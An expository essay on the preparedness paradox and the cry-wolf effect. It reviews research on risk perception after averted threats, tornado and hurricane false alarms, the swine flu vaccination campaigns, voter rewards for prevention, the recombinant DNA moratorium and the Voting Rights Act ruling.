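Baron and Hershey's studies of gambling decisions are closer to averted threats. Some students learned the outcomes of both the chosen gamble and the rejected one. They judged the choice more favorably when the rejected gamble would have turned out badly. After successful prevention, the rejected option is doing nothing, and people cannot see what would have happened. If the result carries over, evidence that an unprepared comparison group fared badly should make people judge the decision to prepare more favorably. A test showing that an unrepaired machine fails might do the same.

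### Does a precaution make the danger seem smaller?

In a study reported in 2008, the psychologist Orit Tykocinski asked train commuters in Israel to rate their chances of needing serious surgery, physiotherapy or nursing care in the next five years. Those who first answered questions about their health insurance gave lower ratings than those who answered them afterwards. Later researchers called this a "protection effect". The reminder accounted for about 13% of the variation in the ratings, which is a large effect for such a small prompt.

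Insurance pays for treatment but does not keep anyone healthy, so the commuters had no good reason to expect fewer operations. Tykocinski thought the reminder had made risks in general seem less likely to them.

van Wolferen, Inbar and Zeelenberg (2013), in *Magical thinking in predictions of negative events*, repeated the experiment three times and did not find the effect. The table gives the average of the three health ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It also gives each study's chance of detecting an effect as large as Tykocinski's, using figures the researchers corrected after publication.

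| People in the analysis | Chance of detecting the original effect | Insurance questions first | Insurance questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Dutch students | 59% | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| 62 Dutch train commuters | 85% | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| 354 insured Americans, online | almost 100% | 1.60 | 1.60 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and if anything, the reminder seemed to make illness feel more likely to the commuters. The first study was too small to mean much by itself. The third is much stronger evidence because it had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

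Tykocinski suggested to the researchers that older people might show the effect more strongly, but among the Dutch commuters the reminder tended to raise older people's ratings more than younger people's. Van Wolferen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in Israel, where war and terrorism could make people more sensitive to risk. The effect may still exist there, but the simplest explanation is that the original result was a fluke.

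The same team found some evidence that neglecting a precaution makes a danger seem larger. They asked 133 students to imagine a class in which the teacher picks someone to summarise the week's reading. On a scale from 1 to 10, students who imagined skipping the reading rated their chance of being picked at 6.2. Those who imagined preparing as usual and those who imagined preparing extremely well both rated it at 5.2. In a second study of 271 students, the differences were smaller, and an effect appeared only with a more lenient statistical test. So people may feel they are tempting fate when they go without protection, but extra protection did not make the danger seem smaller.

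Research on germs may point the other way. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Avoiding germs in our daily lives* describes an experiment on how strongly people react when others break social norms. Aversion to germs had opposite effects on these reactions, depending on whether the researchers had first raised the threat of germs. The psychologist Shinobu Kitayama thinks that people who routinely take precautions can come to underestimate a real threat when it arises. That is possible, but reactions to broken social norms are a very indirect measure of how dangerous people think an infection is.

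### COVID-19

The "prevention paradox" that worried Drosten in 2020 follows from simple arithmetic. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a disease puts many patients in intensive care, it will overwhelm hospitals even when only a small share of the population has it. To protect hospitals, a government has to keep infections so rare that most people don't know anyone who is ill.

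Suppose one person in a thousand is infected at a given time. Someone with 100 acquaintances has only about a 10% chance of knowing an infected person. If one person in twenty has a cold, the chance of knowing someone with a cold is over 99%. People who judged only by their acquaintances would conclude that colds are the bigger problem.

Contreras and colleagues warn that people can mistake this lack of illness around them for a sign that the authorities overreacted. They expect this mistake to depend on trust and social cohesion, since people who feel part of a common effort may see the lack of illness as a shared success. They explain why people lack first-hand evidence of the danger, but they did not measure how many draw the wrong conclusion. We cannot tell from the German arguments of 2020 either, because some people who attacked the closures may have thought the virus was harmless,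 while others may have accepted the danger and objected to the harm the closures caused.

An Italian survey seems at first to contradict the paradox. Lanciano, Graziano and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Perceptions and Psychological Effects During the Italian COVID-19 Emergency*, questioned 980 volunteers in mid-April 2020, halfway through the national lockdown. People who thought the containment measures were effective perceived more risk of several kinds. On scales from 0 to 10, each extra point of belief in the measures went with 0.14 points more concern about health, 0.17 points more perceived risk to both work and personal relationships, and 0.22 points more to the economy and political institutions. Belief in the measures was not significantly linked to how likely people thought they or others were to catch the virus or die of it.

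Lanciano and colleagues suggest that believing in a measure confirms to people that the threat is real, which sustains their fear. But the fear could also have come first, if frightened people wanted to believe that the lockdown was working. Only the link with health concern is about the disease itself. The lockdown was closing workplaces and keeping friends apart, so anyone who thought it was powerful had good reason to expect it to damage jobs and friendships. About 90% of the volunteers lived in southern Italy and the islands, where the first wave was mild, but television was reporting deaths every day at the time of the survey, so they could hardly have thought that nothing was happening.

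Other surveys had conflicting results. Lanciano and colleagues cite a ten-country survey in which people who thought their own precautions made a difference perceived more risk, while those who thought their country's actions made a difference perceived less.

For *Epidemic risk perceptions in Italy and Sweden driven by authority responses* (2022), Raffetti, Mondino and Di Baldassarre surveyed more than 4,000 people in the two countries in August 2020 and a similar number in November. Italy had ordered people to stay at home in the spring, while Sweden had relied much more on recommendations. Where policy was stricter, people had 1.7 times the odds of rating epidemics as more likely, and about three times the odds of rating their impact as higher. Extra deaths in a person's own region made little difference. Each additional 10% of deaths raised the odds of a higher likelihood rating by only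 3% in Italy and 7% in Sweden.

These results suggest that people take a government's restrictions as a sign of how serious a threat is. But strictness was measured only at the national level, so the comparison covers just two countries at two dates, which also differed in many other ways. For example, a second wave was under way by November, which would have both tightened restrictions and increased people's fears.

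August, which fell between the two waves, was the closest the study came to a quiet outcome. That month, Italians had 37% lower odds than Swedes of giving a higher rating for the likelihood of epidemics, but 79% higher odds for the impact on themselves. A single question about "risk" would have hidden this difference. Someone who has lived through a strict lockdown might sensibly think that another epidemic is less likely but would be terrible.

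### From luck to protection

Most surveys of perceived risk could not detect the preparedness paradox even if it were common, because they ask how likely a flood or an infection is with the existing protection in place. A resident behind a good levee is right to give a low answer. To detect the paradox, a survey would have to ask how likely a flood would be without the levee.

A direct experiment would give everyone the same warning and tell them that it has a 50% chance of being true and how well the protection works. Everyone would then learn that nothing happened, but one group would be told that people had used the protection and the other that nobody had. Each person would estimate how likely it is that the threat was real. With the figures from the earlier worked example, the correct answers would be about 48% for the first group and 9% for the second. Answers near 9% from the first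 group would show the preparedness paradox.

Direct experiments on the paradox are still scarce in 2026. The near-miss experiments are the best substitute, and some of their findings probably apply to deliberate prevention. An outcome without harm reassures people, even experts and even when they have the relevant probabilities. People who ignore the role of luck after researchers have pointed it out will probably also overlook a repair that nobody mentions to them. Visible harm removes the reassurance, and this probably applies to prevention too, since the effect depends on what people can see rather than on why the disaster was avoided.

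The effect may not be the same size when prevention, rather than luck, averts the harm. Prevention often involves people, equipment and spending that the public can see and credit. Most Americans, for example, credited the Y2K repairs for the calm while the repairs were still in the news. A lucky escape also involves an event, such as a storm or a fire, that people can learn to describe as a disaster that almost happened, whereas successful prevention may leave no such event. The paradox should therefore be most common when the protection works almost completely and people have forgotten it or never knew about it. It should be rarer when people can see the protection working or when some of the harm still occurs.

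## What happens to those who warned or prepared

When a predicted harm doesn't occur, people may take the danger less seriously, or they may lose trust in the person who warned them. These reactions often occur together, but either can happen alone. For example, a patient whose biopsy comes back clear stops worrying about the lump but trusts the doctor who ordered the test as much as before.

Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies below a dam whose warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, and trust in the siren has fallen. One resident told Nautilus that she would still feel a rush of panic if she heard it, but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. She presumably fears a dam failure as much as ever, but no longer trusts the siren to warn of one.

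Bayes' rule gives some reason for both losses. Suppose an observer thinks a warner is equally likely to be careful (80% of warnings true) or careless (20% true). The observer then gives the threat a 50% chance of being real, as in the earlier example. If protection stops 90% of disasters, a quiet outcome should lower the observer's confidence that the warner is careful from 50% to about 49%. An observer who ignores the protection lowers it to about 25%, and lowers belief in the threat to 9%. The preparedness paradox therefore damages the warner's reputation, but less than it damages belief in the danger, because even a careful warner is sometimes wrong.

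### Tornado warnings

The cry-wolf effect is easiest to study in weather forecasting, because forecasters issue so many warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings end without a tornado in the warned area. Taking shelter does not stop a tornado, so preparation cannot explain why none occurred.

The most worrying evidence comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

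Reducing false alarms would not necessarily save lives, however, because a forecaster who issues fewer of them will usually miss more tornadoes or warn of them later. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so they saw no benefit in trading one for the other.

Casualty figures do not record whether anyone ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured responses more directly by asking people, within a month of a real warning, what they had done. People had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action where the local false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

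These people did not seem to know that false alarms were common. When asked to rate how common they were from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was over 50% in most areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they took action. People may become slower to respond without keeping count, or places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter.

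A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, participants estimated that 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, while the average in their counties was about 87%. The actual rate in their county did not predict whether they had taken action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point added to their estimate.

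Cause and effect may be reversed in this last result, since people who took shelter for nothing have good reason to remember the false alarm. The surveys were also unlikely to detect an effect of the true false alarm ratio, because it was very high almost everywhere. For about 30% of participants, every recent tornado warning in their county had been a false alarm.

Lim and colleagues also asked people why they had not acted in a past tornado. People were about three times as likely to say they had not thought the storm was a threat as to say they had doubted the alert's accuracy. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Some 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. People were predicting their own behaviour, though, and may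 have given the answers that sounded responsible.

### Hurricane evacuations

The unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha had little influence on whether South Carolinians left for Hurricane Fran, even though evacuating costs far more than sheltering from a tornado and might therefore cause more resentment when it proves unnecessary. The governor gave almost identical orders for both storms. In *Crying Wolf*, a talk on the study that found this, Dow (1998) reported that 42% of the coastal residents surveyed had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, which was stronger but also came ashore in North Carolina. About three-quarters made the same choice both times.

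Only 6–8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Dow found that officials had lost significant credibility, but nobody had surveyed these residents before Bertha, so they may never have had much trust in the governor's advice. People could distrust officials and still leave because they checked the forecast for themselves.

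Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, followed 123 residents of one county through six threatening storms.

| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 mph | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 mph | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 mph | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 mph | 17% |
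| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 mph | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 mph | 7% |

Hurricanes Bertha and Bonnie had the same highest wind speed, but slightly more people evacuated for Bonnie, after two near misses. Most evacuated for Floyd, after several more. The only hint of fatigue came with Irene, a month after Floyd, when fewer people evacuated than for the slightly weaker Dennis. These residents were probably more cautious than their neighbours, since they had agreed to repeated surveys. In a separate telephone survey, 62% of people from the same county said they had evacuated for Floyd.

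Floyd also shows that people can criticise officials over a warning without thinking the warning itself was wrong. About half a million South Carolinians evacuated, and some took over 15 hours to drive 100 miles. Critics asked why the state had no plan to open both sides of the motorway to outbound traffic, and the governor apologised. Support for evacuating as a precaution remained strong, and by the following June the state had a plan for reversing the lanes.

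### An experiment with road salt

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms people receive while keeping everything else the same. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiment more fully. The final analysis covered 354 students, who each made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

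Most participants also received advice from a computer. For some, it recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, which produced many false alarms. For others, the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Share of those warnings that were false alarms | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance (1.00 = advice made no difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
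| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, which is the cry-wolf effect. But compliance fell sharply in the last group, although trust was highest there. A computer that issues warnings only at a 40% chance or higher misses many nights when salting is worthwhile, and participants seem to have noticed. So people who warn only when they are nearly certain may be trusted more but have no more influence.

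Telling participants the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. With the 20% rule, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions. Moving from the 20% rule to the 30% rule without giving the probability did not significantly change trust, compliance or decisions. The false-alarm ratios covered only a narrow range, though, and students playing for a few dollars had little reason to become angry with a computer.

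### Why the findings differ

False alarms should discourage people more when the precaution is expensive. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Going down to the basement takes a few minutes and may save a life, so a family can think most tornado warnings are wrong and still sensibly obey them. If leaving home costs $1,000 and prevents a $10,000 loss, leaving is worthwhile only when the chance of that loss is above 10%. A few false alarms could push a person's estimate of that chance below 10%.

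Most of these studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is weaker for hurricanes than for tornadoes, although cost alone would make it stronger. Warning time may explain the difference. A hurricane takes days to arrive, and coastal residents can watch its path on television. A tornado warning gives people about 13 minutes on average, so they have to rely on the warning itself and on their habits.

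People can also see why a hurricane warning was reasonable when the storm destroys houses in the next state. But the US National Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. People do seem to care about the reason. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, over three-quarters of those who understood the term volunteered an opinion on whether such warnings were justified. These opinions did not predict whether they took shelter, though, and none of these studies tested what happens when a forecaster explains a false alarm. Stating the probability beforehand, as in the salt experiment, partly explains a false alarm in advance.

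Frequent false alarms probably make some people slower to respond, but the effect is moderate and many people keep taking precautions. The effect of a single large warning like Y2K is less clear. People can learn how reliable a siren is by hearing it dozens of times, but they can learn little from a single warning about the person who gave it, and that person may not have another to give for years.

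### Two influenza warnings

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and tests suggested that more than 200 others on the base had caught it. Scientists thought the virus was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating almost the whole country. President Ford announced the plan in March, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine starting in October.

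The epidemic never came. In December the government suspended the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most people recover but some die. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. In February 1977 the new administration's health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer from his post.

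The 1976 swine flu scare was a false alarm rather than an averted threat. The virus had stopped spreading months before the first injection, and more than three-quarters of Americans stayed well without the vaccine. David Sencer, the CDC's director, argued that nobody could have known this in March. Vaccinating a country takes months, and flu can spread across it in weeks, so waiting for an epidemic would have left too little time to act.

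Califano asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to investigate. In their 1978 report, they accepted that the threat deserved a response but criticised officials for deciding too much at once. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and waited for signs of spread before injecting anyone. Officials also had not decided in advance what evidence would make them change course. These criticisms concern the decision itself, so outcome bias does not explain them. But without the paralysis cases, the inquiry would probably have been less critical or not have happened at all.

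In 2009 a different swine flu did spread around the world, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that June. It proved milder than many governments had feared. Critics, led by the German politician Wolfgang Wodarg, accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe concluded that the response had wasted large sums and caused unjustified fear, and it criticised the WHO's secrecy. The same month the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on flu drugs had been paid by the drugs' makers, and that the WHO had not disclosed this.

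The WHO's member states had an independent committee, chaired by Fineberg, review the response. Its 2011 report found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it faulted the organisation for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for using a pandemic alert system that measured a virus's spread but not its severity. The WHO had also removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, just before declaring one that did not obviously fit that description. The committee thought this change was innocent but badly explained.

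Critics who called the 2009 swine flu pandemic fake were wrong. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, but an international team estimated in 2012 that the true number was about 284,500, most of them people under 65. The criticism that governments had over-prepared was fairer. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated only about six million people. Critics mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for years over the order. When France ran short of masks in 2020, many commentators decided that she had been right to stockpile.

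In France, the loss of trust spread well beyond the officials who gave the warning. In national health surveys, the share of adults who were unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, kept her post, and member states reappointed her in 2012. Sencer's vaccine had injured people while the disease had harmed almost nobody, but politics also worked against him, since a new government had taken office. Chan answered to governments that had bought the vaccine themselves. (One brand of the 2009 vaccine was later linked to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, mostly in children, but this did not end her career.)

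Neither case shows how the public treats people whose warnings led to successful prevention. The 1976 vaccine prevented no epidemic, and in many countries the 2009 vaccine arrived too late to explain why the pandemic was mild. Someone whose advice had worked would at least have a better defence, provided the public could see the evidence.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians decide on most large precautions, and they care about elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used records of American disasters, federal spending and presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 to check whether the president's party gained votes in counties that received more money. Doubling relief payments before an election raised that party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average, while spending on preparedness brought no detectable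 gain.

They also estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If so, governments could save a great deal by moving money from relief to preparedness, but they would lose votes. The estimate is an average for past spending, so it does not show that the next dollar would prevent as much damage. Counties that apply for preparedness money may also be better run, which could itself reduce damage.

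Healy and Malhotra's result does not show that voters think prevention is pointless. Relief arrives as a cheque after a frightening event, while preparedness money may pay for a drainage channel that few people notice. The federal government also spent far less on preparedness than on relief, which makes any electoral reward for it harder to detect.

Later research suggests that voters value prevention more than this. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, forthcoming in the Journal of Politics, reports strong support for prevention, even among the groups least supportive of it. People kept their view when researchers changed the wording or gave them opposing arguments, and they would accept higher taxes, less disaster relief or cuts to other programmes. The study also found that election results fit these preferences. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as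 much as relief* summarises similar findings by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who think legislators underestimate public support for preparedness.

Both sets of findings could be right. A survey question draws attention to prevention, whereas in an election voters have to notice for themselves what their government has done. A candidate may therefore win more votes by campaigning on flood defences than a president does by quietly paying for them.

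Even voters who understand the danger may not get the prevention they want. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. These voters are fully rational and certain that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect it at very high rates.

Suspicion of private motives can keep officials from preparing enough. Suppose a governor proposes an expensive flood wall, and voters cannot tell whether the river is dangerous or the governor wants to reward a friend who builds walls. If they treat a large request as a sign of corruption, an honest governor will ask for too little in order to look honest, even if nobody has misjudged the threat. After a flood, the damage is visible and a request for money arouses less suspicion.

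### When over-preparing is the safe choice

Quiggin describes the opposite incentive inside the organisations that prepared for Y2K. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for the money saved, but would take the blame if an important system broke. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong, everyone could credit the repairs. Colleagues who reason this way make the opposite mistake from the one in the preparedness paradox, because they credit the repairs even though nothing might have gone wrong without them.

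The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, especially in the United States. Jurors could easily understand the Y2K fault, and Quiggin notes that juries have little sympathy for an organisation that knowingly ran a small risk. A complete repair was possible, so a company that skipped it would have had no good excuse. Nobody sued over excessive repairs afterwards. Quiggin thinks the legal threat helps explain why English-speaking countries, which have similar legal systems, responded most strongly, although some other countries also spent heavily.

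Sceptics of Y2K spending faced a similar problem. If a sceptic inside a company was right, the company and society got the savings, but if the sceptic was wrong, much of the harm fell on him or her. Quiggin suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its devil's advocate, and evaluating expensive precautions after the event. He doubts that either measure would have prevented the excess spending on Y2K, but thinks they might have reduced it.

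Quiggin's account fits the late 1990s better than earlier years. The British bank manager who pressed for Y2K repairs in 1986 lost the argument and resigned. Preparing became the safe choice only once auditors, regulators and competitors expected it. Quiggin also infers these incentives from the lack of blame afterwards, without comparing the careers of managers who prepared and those who did not.

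Over-preparing is safest for a decision-maker when a failure could be traced to them, most similar organisations are also preparing, and somebody else pays. A hospital manager buying a spare generator is one example. Prevention is a poor choice for an elected official when voters cannot see the work and any disaster would probably strike under a successor. A mayor who replaces old storm drains may get complaints about the roadworks and no thanks for preventing a flood. The mayor's engineers may still want the largest drains available, because they would be held responsible for a flood.

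Asking for a vaccine seemed at first to be the safe choice for an official in Sencer's position, since he would have been ruined if a pandemic had come and he had not asked for one. But over-preparing stopped being safe once doctors could count the people his vaccine had paralysed. He also could not credit the vaccine with the absence of a pandemic, because most Americans had never received it.

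## Whether protections are kept once the danger is out of sight

Doubt about a danger does harm only if somebody removes the protection or enough people stop using it. The reasons for removing a protection are easiest to check when the committee or court that made the decision recorded them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, such as a frog and a bacterium. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was trying to add genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's DNA into E. coli, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people, and Berg dropped that experiment. By 1973 other Californian scientists had made the technique much simpler.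 According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg then kept getting calls from researchers who wanted his materials for experiments whose risks they had not considered.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Some would have given bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and others involved animal viruses (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Nobody had evidence that such experiments had caused harm. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

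The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be liable for accidents. The next morning the participants agreed to resume work with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). The scientists had no new proof that the experiments were safe. They ended the moratorium because they had agreed on precautions to replace it, and they still ruled out the most dangerous work.

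The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the agreement into detailed rules. When its committee drafted a version looser than the Asilomar recommendations, 48 biologists signed a protest and the committee tightened it. The rules of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. They also required weakened bacteria for some experiments. At the middle of the three levels of biological containment, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

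### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The rules stayed almost unchanged for thirty months, and then NIH relaxed them in steps. Most of the changes concerned K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli that about 80% of the studies used.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Less containment for most experiments, and none required for some |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments with K-12 |
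| July 1981 | Experiments with K-12 exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

NIH had some good evidence before it took the first step. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. They relied on what was already known about the strain. In 1975, for example, British researchers had reported that K-12 soon died out in the gut when they fed it to volunteers.

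NIH did little testing of its own before it relaxed the rules, and proposed a programme of risk experiments only in April 1979, three months after first relaxing them. Opponents of the research had gone to court to stop an earlier project that used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. In March 1979, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that animals fed the virus's DNA did not become infected. Injected DNA could infect mice, but at least 10,000 times less efficiently than the virus itself. These results were reassuring about the DNA alone, but the experiments did not test bacteria carrying it.

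The absence of accidents also influenced people. In February 1978 Berg wrote in a draft letter that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. By the rule of thumb for clean records, 250 studies without harm are compatible with a risk of up to 1.2% per study, which is far too high if the harm could be an epidemic. Researchers had also been working under safety rules, so the record was weak evidence about the danger without them. Western Europe had guidelines too, so it could not serve as an unprotected comparison group. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how one European organisation helped to shape the guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

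Gradually relaxing the rules produced better evidence about the risk. After NIH exempted the E. coli strain K-12, thousands of laboratories used it with fewer precautions, and by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard.

Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that social interests, including those of governments, companies and scientists, settled the matter while the technical problems remained unresolved. Some evidence supports her. NIH relaxed the rules before starting its main testing programme, and scientists had lobbied hard against legislation. But those who wanted looser rules did not always get them. In 1981 two prominent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the rules voluntary. A working group rejected the idea, and NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory, according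 to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Distillations reports that the rules became voluntary in 1981, but Johnson's account dates from the time and gives the votes. The most likely explanation is that expert knowledge of K-12 justified the first step, while pressure from scientists and industry made NIH less inclined to wait for more tests.

By 1995 Berg and the biochemist Maxine Singer, another organiser of Asilomar, accepted that those who had seen no risk were right. Millions of experiments had caused no known harm to public health, and scientists had learned that species exchange DNA in nature (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*). The warning was therefore largely a false alarm, and relaxing the rules was not an example of the preparedness paradox. Experiments with toxin genes are a partial exception, because scientists kept restricting them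 and so never found out what would happen without precautions.

### Watson, Berg and the fiftieth anniversary

James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but turned against the moratorium within months, so years of calm were not what changed his mind. He voted against the Asilomar statement, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and in 1977 compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. The comparison is poor, because the lack of a nuclear war does not show that one was unlikely.

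Berg also came to think that the danger had been exaggerated, but he and Watson disagreed about whether it had been right to issue the warning. Berg wavered in 1977, when city councils and Congress were threatening to restrict the research, telling a television interviewer that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. He won a Nobel Prize in 1980, and Distillations reports that he later took pride in Asilomar. The prize was for his science, so it does not show that people reward caution, but the false alarm evidently did not ruin him. It may have helped that he had stopped his own experiments first and said publicly when the evidence changed.

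Fredrickson argued in 1991 that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm or by the benefits of the research, since the participants could not have known either. The 2025 anniversary assessments mostly avoid doing so. The historian Luis Campos told Distillations that highly trained people disagreed and kept changing their minds, and that we should try to recover that uncertainty. Baltimore said things would have been "a lot worse" if scientists had not acted. He may be right that they avoided harsher laws, but their warning also helped start the public alarm that led to the bills in Congress.

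The rules may have done little long-term harm. Scheffler (2025) finds in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there instead of hindering research. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT are also there, so the rules were hardly the main reason for the cluster, but they did not drive the industry away.

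### The pause on virus experiments, 2014–2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Several near misses had come to light that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers on the National Institutes of Health campus had found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, but this time the near misses alarmed officials instead of reassuring them.

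The pause affected about twenty projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. Meanwhile, a consulting firm analysed the risks and benefits, and an advisory board concluded in 2016 that a small share of this research needed extra oversight. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and a government panel began reviewing risky proposals one by one. Officials had said from the start that the pause would last until they had a policy, so its end does not show they had stopped worrying.

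The new protection was much narrower than the pause. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, partly because funding agencies decided which ones to send it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous experiments of this kind. The White House cited the possibility that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, so suspicion was enough to bring the protection back, even though scientists still disagree about the virus's origin.

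### Throwing away the umbrella

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 made places with a history of racial discrimination, most of them in the American South, get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress renewed this requirement four times, most recently in 2006, when the Senate voted unanimously to extend it for 25 years. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that decided which places needed approval, so the requirement no longer applied to them.

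Chief Justice John Roberts argued that conditions had changed. In Alabama in 1965, 69% of eligible white people and 19% of eligible Black people were registered to vote. By 2004 the figures were 74% and 73%. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in her dissent that ending oversight because it was working was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

Ginsburg's argument holds only if discrimination was still a threat, and she had evidence that it was. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department blocked more than 700 proposed voting changes as discriminatory. Roberts pointed out that the share of proposals blocked had fallen from 14% in the first decade of the Voting Rights Act to less than 0.2% in the last decade before its renewal. This may mean that officials no longer wanted to discriminate, or that they had stopped submitting plans they knew would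 fail. Ginsburg's better evidence was that the places under oversight had less than a quarter of the country's population but had accounted for 56% of successful lawsuits since 1982 under another part of the Act, which applied everywhere.

Roberts agreed that the discrimination had been real and gave the Act much of the credit for reducing it. But he argued that Congress could not treat states differently on the basis of data from the 1960s and 1970s. People can therefore remove a protection they believe worked, if they think the danger has passed or that the protection is unfair.

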